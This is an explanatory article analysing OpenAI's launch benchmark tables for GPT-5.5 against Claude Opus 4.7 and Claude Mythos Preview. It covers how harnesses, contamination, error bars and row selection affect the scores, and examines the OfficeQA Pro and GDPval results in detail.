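# OpenAI's launch benchmarks for GPT-5.5 against Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview

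## The models compared and how a benchmark score is produced

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a large language model, on April 23, 2026, and published tables of benchmark scores with the launch. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI's launch page, has 20 rows with scores for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which its rival Anthropic had released a week earlier. GPT-5.5 leads on 12 of these rows and trails on eight, including SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. The tables have no column for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model available only to selected organizations, and neither developer tested it side by side with GPT-5.5.

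### The models and who could use them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of the three models, on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, a program that lets organizations responsible for important software use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A model that finds such flaws can also help someone exploit them, and the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's capability and safety tests, gives this as the main reason for withholding general release. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other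 organizations. It opened the program to about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October it was moving the members into a broader program with newer models, so the April scores describe a generation that Anthropic has since replaced.

Anthropic then released Opus 4.7 to everyone on April 16. It described the model as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview, a concession Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills specifically, so a low cybersecurity score in OpenAI's tables may partly reflect a deliberate choice by Anthropic.

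OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 to paying users of ChatGPT and to users of Codex, its coding product. The next day it made the model available to developers through its API, the interface other software uses to call a model. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 Pro, which it describes in its system card (OpenAI, 2026) as the same underlying model with a setting that uses extra parallel computation for each answer.

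Developers pay by the token, a short piece of text. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The corresponding prices are $30 and $180 for the Pro version, $5 and $25 for Opus 4.7, and $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview after its partners' free period. The cost of a job also depends on how a model splits text into tokens and how many tokens it uses for reasoning. The same input can produce as much as 35% more tokens in Opus 4.7 than in its predecessor.

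The lack of a direct comparison between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is partly due to timing. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card before GPT-5.5 was released, so the card compares Mythos Preview with OpenAI's older GPT-5.4. OpenAI then chose Opus 4.7 as the Claude model for its own tables. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Buntz (2026) noted in *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*, published in the trade magazine R&D World, that neither card compares the two models, and put the scores from both companies' documents side by side. Whether that comparison is meaningful depends on how each score was produced.

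### From a task to a percentage

Many of the benchmarks test agents, which are models that act over many steps instead of answering once. One example is Terminal-Bench, which covers work at a computer's command line. According to the research group Epoch AI, each Terminal-Bench task is a folder with an instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer prepared for the job) and a test script.

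A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around it that gives it tools, carries out its commands and ends the run. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, the model replies with a command, and the harness executes the command in the container and sends back the output. This repeats until the model reports that it is finished or reaches a limit. The test script then checks the final state of the container and records a pass or a fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

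Harnesses differ a good deal. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three that programmers use. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only the command line, and a run stops when its history exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. Anthropic's Claude Code adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, starts every task with a long set of standing instructions, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

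Whoever runs the test also chooses the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model may think before it answers or acts. OpenAI ran its GPT models at "xhigh" in a research environment whose output can differ slightly from public ChatGPT's. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at "max" for most of its tests. Each company names its own levels, and there is no common scale for comparing them.

Limits on tokens and time also affect the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Mythos Preview could use up to a million tokens per task and output up to 32,000 tokens per request, within a time limit. Anthropic notes that the time limit makes the score sensitive to server speed, because the same model completes fewer steps on slower machines before time runs out. A run that hits a limit usually counts as a failure. Liu and Han, for instance, exclude an attempt only when the testing equipment breaks down.

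Because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, careful testers repeat each task and average the results. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, 445 in all, and reported the mean. It is worth checking that a score is an average, because other ways of counting the attempts can give very different results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9% if one success in five was enough, and 15.5% if all five had to succeed.

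A test script grades most coding benchmarks, and another model or a human expert grades the rest. Any of these graders can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its earlier model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic also describes an audit of Terminal-Bench that found a task whose instructions didn't specify where to save a script, although the test checked for it in one particular location.

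### How far the harness moves a score

A score describes a model under particular test conditions, and the harness is the condition that researchers have argued about most. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strong claim that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. In its most striking example, Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That is a gap of 9.5 points, while the scores of six leading models in the standard harness differed by at most 4.9 points. The paper says an experiment that varied models and harnesses separately would refute its claim if the choice of model accounted for more of the variation in scores.

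Later experiments have mostly found the same. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success or failure, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. Liu and Han added a control that earlier work had lacked by rerunning the same model in the same harness. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning in the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they ran in all three harnesses, had pass rates between 93.1% and 95.1% on a larger, easier set of tasks.

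They did find exceptions with the harness OpenCode. It trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not resume answers that had hit a length cap, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another, though on only the 45 hard tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. The harness had a far bigger effect on token use, which differed by a factor of up to 40 per solved task.

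*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is the most directly relevant to OpenAI's tables because it tested Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a third model on long AI research tasks. It ran each model in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in the harness made by the model's own developer, which for Opus is Claude Code. The three models ranked in the same order in every harness.

Liu and Han suggest two reasons why Zhang and colleagues saw such large effects. Most of the published gaps come from single runs, and the harnesses were often not equally well connected to the benchmark. In one study they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. For models as strong as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, switching between two well-built harnesses would most likely change the score by a few points. That is enough to produce or erase a lead of one or two points, but it would rarely account for a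 lead of ten. Effort and time limits can add to the effect. For example, corrected tasks and longer limits together raised Mythos Preview's Terminal-Bench score by ten points.

### Contamination and memorization

A model can also pass a task because the answer was already available to it. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs with web access because, in 71% of the attempts by two families of models, the agent had fetched the published fix from GitHub, where the original projects keep their code. Cutting the network connection solved this problem, but it doesn't help when the answers were in the model's training data.

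Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. It makes memorization possible but not certain. Memorization is reproducing an answer seen in training instead of working it out. According to its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its training data for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about reading scientific charts, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs. It then altered 100 items so that the right answer changed while the difficulty stayed about the same. A model that had merely memorized the answers should have done worse on the altered items. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models did better on them, so memorization probably added little to the original score. For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark built from exam and textbook material, Anthropic saw no way to write enough comparable variants, and it left the score out of the card.

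Coding benchmarks are vulnerable to memorization because they draw on public projects, whose fixes crawlers can collect for training data. Developers try to filter this material out, but Anthropic still saw signs of memorization in all three SWE-bench tests it screened, including SWE-Bench Pro. Memorization can affect some models more than others, depending on their training data, so it can distort comparisons between models as well as inflate their scores.

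### The size of the chance error

Even a clean test under fixed conditions has a margin of error, because it samples a limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that the benchmark's makers could have chosen. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, one attempt each, the standard error of its score is

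SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the standard error of the difference between models A and B is

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² ).

The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% interval.

On an invented benchmark of 400 tasks, model A scores 66% and model B 60%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The difference of 6 points has a standard error of 3.4, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to +12.7. Since the interval includes zero, A's lead could be luck. Standard errors are larger when a benchmark has fewer tasks. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a single-attempt score of 80% has a standard error of 4.2 points.

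This calculation overstates the uncertainty when both models are tested on the same tasks, as they normally are. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so some of the random variation from the choice of tasks cancels out. Miller's formula for paired results subtracts 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × r under the square root, where r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. If r is 0.5, the standard error in the example falls to 2.4 points and the interval becomes +1.3 to +10.7, which makes A's lead hard to attribute to chance. But calculating r requires both models' results on each task, and OpenAI's launch tables give only one percentage per model.

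In other cases the simple formula understates the standard error because it assumes that tasks are independent. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the formula's estimate. Coding benchmarks with many tasks from one project may have a milder form of the same problem.

When a model attempts each task once, the formula includes the random variation between attempts, but only repeated runs can separate it from the variation due to which tasks were chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 tasks with nothing changed. The best and worst runs of a single agent were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the spread persisted at the setting that should in theory make a model's output repeatable. A lead of 2 or 3 points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that one model is better,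 even on those 500 tasks. Averaging over several attempts per task reduces the variation between attempts, but not the variation from the choice of tasks. In Miller's worked case, where task difficulty is spread evenly, a second attempt cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

None of these formulas accounts for differences in test conditions. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 with thinking switched off in the Terminus-2 harness, while OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh and, according to Buntz, in a specialized version of its Codex harness. Such a mismatch can bias the whole score in one direction, and adding tasks or attempts does not reduce that bias.

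## What OpenAI's launch tables report

OpenAI's launch page has two tables of scores, one with nine rows near the top and one with 37 rows at the end. Both have columns for GPT-5.5, its predecessor GPT-5.4, the Pro version of each, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The longer table repeats all nine rows of the shorter one with the same figures.

Opus 4.7 has a score in 20 of the 37 rows. OpenAI left the Claude cell blank in 15 rows and entered a score for the older Opus 4.6 in the other two. The table below lists the 20 shared rows in OpenAI's order. The gap is GPT-5.5's score minus Opus 4.7's, in percentage points, so a minus sign means Opus 4.7 leads.

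| Row | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gap | In short table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repair real software projects | 58.6% | 64.3% | −5.7 | no |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at a command line | 82.7% | 69.4% | +13.3 | yes |
| GDPval (wins or ties) | Produce finished work from 44 occupations | 84.9% | 80.3% | +4.6 | yes |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | Research companies' official filings | 60.0% | 64.4% | −4.4 | no |
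| OfficeQA Pro | Calculate answers from old US Treasury documents | 54.1% | 43.6% | +10.5 | no |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 78.7% | 78.0% | +0.7 | yes |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 84.4% | 79.3% | +5.1 | yes |
| MCP Atlas | Combine outside software tools | 75.3% | 79.1% | −3.8 | no |
| FrontierMath Tier 1–3 | Solve hard mathematics problems | 51.7% | 43.8% | +7.9 | yes |
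| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve the hardest problems in the same collection | 35.4% | 22.9% | +12.5 | yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 93.6% | 94.2% | −0.6 | no |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer expert questions from many fields | 41.4% | 46.9% | −5.5 | no |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same, with tools such as web search | 52.2% | 54.7% | −2.5 | no |
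| CyberGym | Reproduce known software flaws | 81.8% | 73.1% | +8.7 | yes |
| Graphwalks BFS, 256k | Search a large network written out as text | 73.7% | 76.9% | −3.2 | no |
| Graphwalks parents, 256k | Find which points link to a given one | 90.1% | 93.6% | −3.5 | no |
| MRCR v2, 128K–256K | Pick out one of eight similar passages in a long text | 87.5% | 59.2% | +28.3 | no |
| MRCR v2, 512K–1M | The same, in a text about four times as long | 74.0% | 32.2% | +41.8 | no |
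| ARC-AGI-1 | Work out the hidden rule of a visual puzzle | 95.0% | 93.5% | +1.5 | no |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder puzzles | 85.0% | 75.8% | +9.2 | no |

GPT-5.5 leads on 12 of these rows and Opus 4.7 on eight.

### The short table and the text around it

Seven of the nine rows in the short table have an Opus 4.7 score, and GPT-5.5 leads on all seven. Across all 20 rows with scores for both models, it leads on 12 and trails on eight. If OpenAI had picked seven of those 20 rows at random, the chance of getting only wins would have been about 1 in 100 (792 of the 77,520 possible sets).

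OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the rows in the short table. It didn't simply pick the widest leads over Opus 4.7, since it left out both MRCR rows and included OSWorld-Verified, where the lead is 0.7 points. It didn't pick the largest gains over GPT-5.4 either, since it included Toolathlon, a test of office and e-commerce tools on which GPT-5.5 gained one point, and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which it gained 11.7. The short table also includes BrowseComp, where Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 by 1.5 points, but no row shows Claude ahead of GPT-5.5.

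Of the benchmarks missing from the short table, SWE-Bench Pro looks the least likely to have been left out by accident. In the text, OpenAI discusses it alongside two other coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the internal Expert-SWE, and the short table includes both of those. OpenAI may have had a principled reason, since it raises the problem of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro in a footnote to the long table. But it still quotes GPT-5.5's score of 58.6% in the text and adds that the model solves more tasks in a single pass "than previous models". GPT-5.5 did beat GPT-5.4, which scored 57.7%, but not Opus 4.7, which had been out for a week and scored 64.3%. OpenAI doesn't mention the Opus 4.7 score in the text.

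OpenAI treats FinanceAgent the same way, quoting GPT-5.5's 60.0% as a strong result without mentioning Opus 4.7's 64.4%. It mentions Opus 4.7 only once in the running text, where it reports that senior engineers who had tested GPT-5.5 found it noticeably stronger than Opus 4.7 at reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI doesn't say how many engineers these were or what work they compared. The tests on which Opus 4.7 did better appear only in the final table.

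The page includes all of the scores, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing eight losses to a direct competitor. The selection matters mostly because short tables are easy to copy and quote.

### Why 12 to 8 is a poor summary

The long table corrects for the selection in the short one, but counting its rows is also a poor way to compare the two models. Ten of the 20 rows come in pairs from five families of tests: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, Graphwalks, MRCR and ARC-AGI. Both rows in each pair favor the same model, so counting rows counts the same strength twice. If each family is counted once, GPT-5.5 leads 9 to 6.

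The count also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. Eight of GPT-5.5's leads are larger than Opus 4.7's largest, which is 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5's median lead is about 9 points, while Opus 4.7's is under 4. Measured by size of lead, 12 to 8 understates GPT-5.5's advantage. Some rows are practically ties. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the gap of 0.6 points is about one question, and the 0.7 points on OSWorld-Verified are two or three of its 361 tasks. Both gaps are well within chance error, but each counts as a full win.

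Averaging the gaps would not solve the problem, because the percentages measure different things and a point on one scale need not be equivalent to a point on another. SWE-Bench Pro reports the share of tasks that pass a test script. GDPval reports the share of tasks on which graders judged the model's work at least as good as a professional's. Graphwalks uses F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of right answers that the model found) as 2PR / (P + R).

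An average would also depend heavily on the two MRCR rows, where the gaps are 28.3 and 41.8 points. These partly reflect an unusual weakness of Opus 4.7. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, reports that the older Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% at 256,000 tokens, above GPT-5.5's 87.5%. He believes it did so with a very large thinking budget, in a way that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. The weakness still affects anyone using Opus 4.7 on such tasks, but it doesn't extend to all long-text tasks. Opus 4.7 is ahead on Graphwalks at about the same length.

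Three of the 15 blank cells are for tests that OpenAI labels as internal: a set of investment-banking models, a set of hacking challenges and Expert-SWE. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests, and the results show only that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4. Six more blanks are for other text lengths in MRCR, another OpenAI benchmark. OpenAI says it left a cell blank for Tau2-bench Telecom, a customer-service test, because other developers had adjusted the prompts and it had not, which is a sensible reason.

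Filling the blanks from published sources would not settle the count of wins. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% on Toolathlon. Anthropic's May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, gives two scores for Opus 4.7: 52.8% from a public leaderboard and 59.3% from Anthropic's own harness. GPT-5.5 beats the first score but not the second.

The count also depends on which OpenAI models are included. GPT-5.5 Pro beats Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, scoring 57.2%, and the older GPT-5.4 Pro narrowly beats Opus 4.7 on GPQA Diamond, scoring 94.4%. Using OpenAI's best model in each row would change the count to 14 to 6, but GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5. It also scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.5 on GDPval.

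The result changes when Anthropic chooses the rows, which is perhaps the best argument against counting them. The summary table in Anthropic's May card has 12 rows with scores for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 leads on seven. It includes both Graphwalks rows but has no rows for FrontierMath, ARC-AGI or MRCR, which accounted for six of GPT-5.5's 12 leads in OpenAI's tables. Some of the benchmarks and scores had also changed by then, so row selection may not explain the whole difference between the two counts. Still, neither company had to misreport anything for its table to favor its own model.

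### Where the Opus scores came from

OpenAI tested its own models, but it seems to have copied most of the Opus 4.7 column. It names a tester for only one row, MCP Atlas, whose scores come from Scale AI, which runs the benchmark. Readers have to infer the origin of the other figures by matching them with scores published elsewhere.

Six of the Opus 4.7 scores in OpenAI's tables are identical to those in Anthropic's May card: SWE-Bench Pro, GPQA Diamond, both versions of Humanity's Last Exam and both Graphwalks rows. Three more, for BrowseComp and the two MRCR lengths, match the figures that AllThings.How, a technology site, took from Anthropic's April system card for Opus 4.7. The OSWorld-Verified score is within a tenth of a point of the one thezvi gives from the same April card. Anthropic also ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 and CyberGym for its own launch, so the Opus 4.7 scores in those two rows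 probably come from Anthropic too. In 12 of the 20 rows, then, each company most likely tested its own model.

On FinanceAgent, OpenAI lists 64.4% for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's May card gives the model's earlier score as 63.4%. Opus 4.7 leads with either score, and the difference may come from a misprint or from separate runs.

The remaining six scores, one on GDPval, two on ARC-AGI, two on FrontierMath and one on OfficeQA Pro, probably came from elsewhere. GDPval is OpenAI's own benchmark, and Anthropic reports only GDPval-AA, a separate version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so OpenAI most likely ran Opus 4.7 on GDPval itself. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI lists 93.5%, but AllThings.How gives 92.0% from Anthropic's card. OpenAI marks both ARC-AGI rows "Verified", the label the benchmark's organizers use for results they have checked, so the scores probably came from the organizers.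 For FrontierMath, OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran Opus 4.7 or took the scores from Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark.

Developers normally copy competitors' published scores into their launch tables. Anthropic's tables for Opus 4.7 used the best reported results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* pointed out that the GPT-5.4 score on Terminal-Bench came from a harness OpenAI had reported itself. This practice has the advantage that each developer has a strong incentive to get the best results from its own model, but scores in the same row can come from different test conditions.

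Even a small difference of this kind can matter, as on Graphwalks. OpenAI published the benchmark, but Anthropic modifies it in two ways. Some questions have no correct points to list, and Anthropic gives an empty answer full marks on these, while the published formula gives it zero. Anthropic also rewords the prompt for the search task to make clear that only points at an exact distance count. Both changes seem reasonable, but if OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 by the original rules, the changes could account for some or all of Opus 4.7's leads of 3.2 and 3.5 points.

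The two rows with Opus 4.6 scores, both for Graphwalks tasks at a million tokens, seem to contain a mismatch that hurt OpenAI's own model. OpenAI lists 41.2% for Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5 on the search task, and 72.0% and 58.5% on the task of finding parent points. Anthropic's May card gives Opus 4.6 only 16.3% and 48.6% at that length, and states that earlier cards had not separated the million-token problems from the easier ones at 256,000 tokens. On the parent task, Opus 4.6 scored 95.4% at the shorter length, and the average of its scores at the two lengths is the 72.0% that OpenAI listed. OpenAI therefore probably compared a combined Claude score with a GPT-5.5 score on the million-token problems alone. The search task fits less well, since its average is 38.7% and OpenAI listed 41.2%. Anthropic's later scores for Opus 4.7 at a million tokens are 40.3% and 56.6%, both lower than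 GPT-5.5's, and including them would make the count 14 to 8.

Differences in effort are harder to trace. OpenAI notes that it ran the GPT models at xhigh in a research environment, but it gives no settings for the Claude column. Even a Claude score labeled xhigh might not be a fair match, because that level is one step below the maximum on Opus 4.7. More effort also doesn't always improve results. Anthropic's May card reports scores on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at max effort and $7,971 at high effort, but Opus 4.8 did worse at max, with $2,992 against $5,787 at high. OpenAI's note is most useful to customers, because it warns them that GPT-5.5 may not reach the listed scores at a lower setting.

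A named outside tester produced all the scores in the MCP Atlas row, where Opus 4.7 leads by 3.8 points. GDPval and ARC-AGI probably also had one tester for both models, and GPT-5.5 leads on those benchmarks. These rows are better evidence about the models than rows that combine two companies' tests, although a single tester can still use a setup that suits one model more than the other.

### The OfficeQA Pro discrepancy

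The two companies' scores differ most on OfficeQA Pro, where OpenAI lists 43.6% for Opus 4.7. A week earlier, Anthropic had published a chart of "document reasoning" scores, which the technology news site The Decoder identified as OfficeQA Pro. The chart shows 80.6% for Opus 4.7, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6, according to a post by the document-software company LlamaIndex carried on the site traeai. The benchmark has 133 questions, so the 37-point difference is about 49 questions.

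Databricks, a data-software company, built the benchmark from historical US Treasury Bulletins. To answer a question, a model must find the right tables in a large collection of documents and calculate a number from them. The tester can give the model the original PDF files or text that software has already extracted from them. With the PDFs, the model must also read the tables correctly, and one misread figure can make the answer wrong. When Databricks introduced the benchmark, it reported that agents working from the PDFs, including one that used Claude Opus 4.5, got less than 45% of all questions right and less than 25% of the hardest ones.

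Anthropic's May card reports that Opus 4.7 scored 65.0% on OfficeQA Pro, using extracted text and tools for running code. The card also says that all models score substantially lower when they work from the raw PDFs. This is probably the main reason OpenAI's figure is lower, at 43.6%. OpenAI doesn't describe its setup, so this is an inference, but 43.6% is a plausible score for a strong model working from PDFs.

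The document format doesn't explain why Anthropic's own figure fell from 80.6% to 65.0%. On May 4, eleven days after the GPT-5.5 launch, Anthropic added a note to its announcement saying it had updated the chart with new OfficeQA Pro scores for Opus 4.7, but it gave no reason. A mix-up with the easier full OfficeQA benchmark seems unlikely, since Opus 4.7 scored only 76.3% on that in the May card.

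Anthropic's announcement already contained a hint that 80.6% was too high. In it, a Databricks executive says Opus 4.7 made 21% fewer errors on OfficeQA Pro than Opus 4.6. Going from Opus 4.6's 57.1% to 80.6% would mean 55% fewer errors, while a 21% reduction would give a score of about 66%, close to the 65.0% that Anthropic later reported. Databricks may have used a different setup, so this is only suggestive, but the 80.6% in the original chart was most likely wrong, and 65.0% is the better figure to use.

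Opus 4.7's 65.0% in Anthropic's harness does not show that it beats GPT-5.5, which scored 54.1% in OpenAI's table. Anthropic has no GPT-5.5 score from its own harness and says that results from differently configured harnesses are not comparable. If OpenAI's two scores come from the same setup, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 in that setup by 10.5 points, or 14 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 18.1% is also odd, because it is 36 points behind GPT-5.5 and no other row in the long table has a gap of even 20 points between those two models. Gemini may be unusually bad at reading these documents, or the harness may have worked poorly with it. Until OpenAI describes the setup, the OfficeQA Pro row is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 reasons better about documents than Opus 4.7.

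## GDPval: professionals' judgements of finished work

GDPval tests whether a model can produce the kind of document a professional would hand to a client or a manager. GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% and Opus 4.7 scores 80.3%. The meaning of these scores depends on who judged the work and what they compared it with. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the benchmark.

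### Occupations, tasks and graders

The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), which gives GDPval its name. In each, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To identify mostly digital occupations, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classify the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation, and set the threshold at 60%. Retail trade has only four occupations on the final list, so the total is 44. The list includes lawyers and software developers, but also registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors.

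Members of each occupation wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable (the finished work), such as a spreadsheet, legal brief, slide deck or edited video. At least three reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. The median public task takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours.

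Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* prints in full a public task from audio and video technicians. The model has to draw a touring band's stage plot, a one-page plan that the band's management sends ahead to each venue. The request describes five musicians and what each needs to hear. The two main singers use in-ear monitors but also want loudspeakers, called wedges, in front of them. The drummer sings too and wants a wedge at about the 10 o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The deliverable is a landscape PDF with icons for all the equipment, the front of the stage at the bottom, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

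Some parts of the plan have a right answer. The wedges must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right, which is the performers' right and therefore the left side of the page, so the bass player's wedge is number 1 and the drummer's is number 5. A plan with the sides swapped would mislead the venue's crew. But a script can't easily check whether the icons are legible or whether a stagehand could use the page in a hurry.

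OpenAI therefore recruited other professionals from the same occupations to grade the work. Each grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and judges whether the model's work is better than, as good as or worse than the task writer's. For the 2025 results, each model attempted every public task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

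Graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### What 84.9% and 80.3% measure

GDPval counts ties in the model's favor, so a model's score is 100% minus its losses. GPT-5.5 lost to the professional 15.1% of the time and Opus 4.7 lost 19.7% of the time. The score compares each model's work with a professional's, not with the other model's.

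The combined score for wins and ties also doesn't show how often a model beat the professional. Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 15, while model B wins 35, ties 50 and loses 15. Both score 85%, although A beat the professional more than twice as often. If a tie counted as half a win, A would score 80% and B 60%. OpenAI published only the combined score in April, so Opus 4.7 could have more outright wins than GPT-5.5 despite its lower score.

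This problem gets worse as models improve. If both models match or beat the professional on four tasks out of five, the scores can't show which of them did better on those four. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could eventually replace the human baseline, which would fix this. However, the April scores still seem to use the human baseline.

A loss doesn't necessarily mean the work was unusable. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the reviewer disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work.

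### How much the 4.6 points can bear

OpenAI doesn't state how many tasks or gradings the April scores are based on. If it used the 220 public tasks, as it did in 2025, the 4.6-point gap amounts to about ten tasks. With one grading per task, the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points for GPT-5.5, 2.7 for Opus 4.7 and 3.6 for the difference. The 95% interval for the difference is then −2.5 to +11.7 points.

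That is a cautious estimate. Both models presumably did the same tasks, and a correlation of 0.5 between their results would reduce the standard error of the gap to 2.6 points, although the interval would still narrowly include zero. Repeated gradings would reduce the standard error further. Using all 1,320 tasks would reduce it to 1.5 points even without a correlation, and the lead would then be unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 probably did better under OpenAI's conditions, but OpenAI has not published enough to rule out chance.

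GPT-5.5 Pro's results are another reason not to read too much into small differences on GDPval. Pro uses more computation than the standard version and beats it by 5.7 points on BrowseComp and by 4.2 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but it scores lower on GDPval, at 82.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* noted the same reversal one generation earlier, when GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% and its Pro version 82.0%.

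This is odd, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort improved the GDPval results of both models they tested. The Pro versions may really be worse at office work, perhaps because they write more than graders want to read, but chance is the simpler explanation. Either way, a difference of 2 or 3 points on GDPval is poor evidence that one model is more capable than another, and GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 is not much larger.

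Test conditions could matter as much as chance. In 2025 the researchers wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images, look at them and fix the layout. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by 5 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or tools behind the April scores. If it gave GPT-5.5 well-tuned instructions and Opus 4.7 generic ones, that alone could explain the lead.

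### People or an automated grader?

OpenAI's launch page doesn't specify who graded the April runs. *Introducing GPT-5.2* attributed that model's 70.9% to "expert human judges", but OpenAI used no such wording for GPT-5.5. The alternative would be OpenAI's automated grader, a GPT-5-based model trained to predict the experts' verdicts. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as less reliable than the experts and says OpenAI doesn't use it to replace them.

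Human grading seems more likely for April as well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* lists that model's 83.0% in the same row as GPT-5.2's 70.9%, and the April table puts GPT-5.5 beside the same 83.0%. Those comparisons would be misleading if OpenAI had changed graders between releases. OpenAI can also afford human grading. Patwardhan and colleagues put a single grading at $86 of a professional's time, so repeating the 2025 procedure would cost roughly $170,000 per model.

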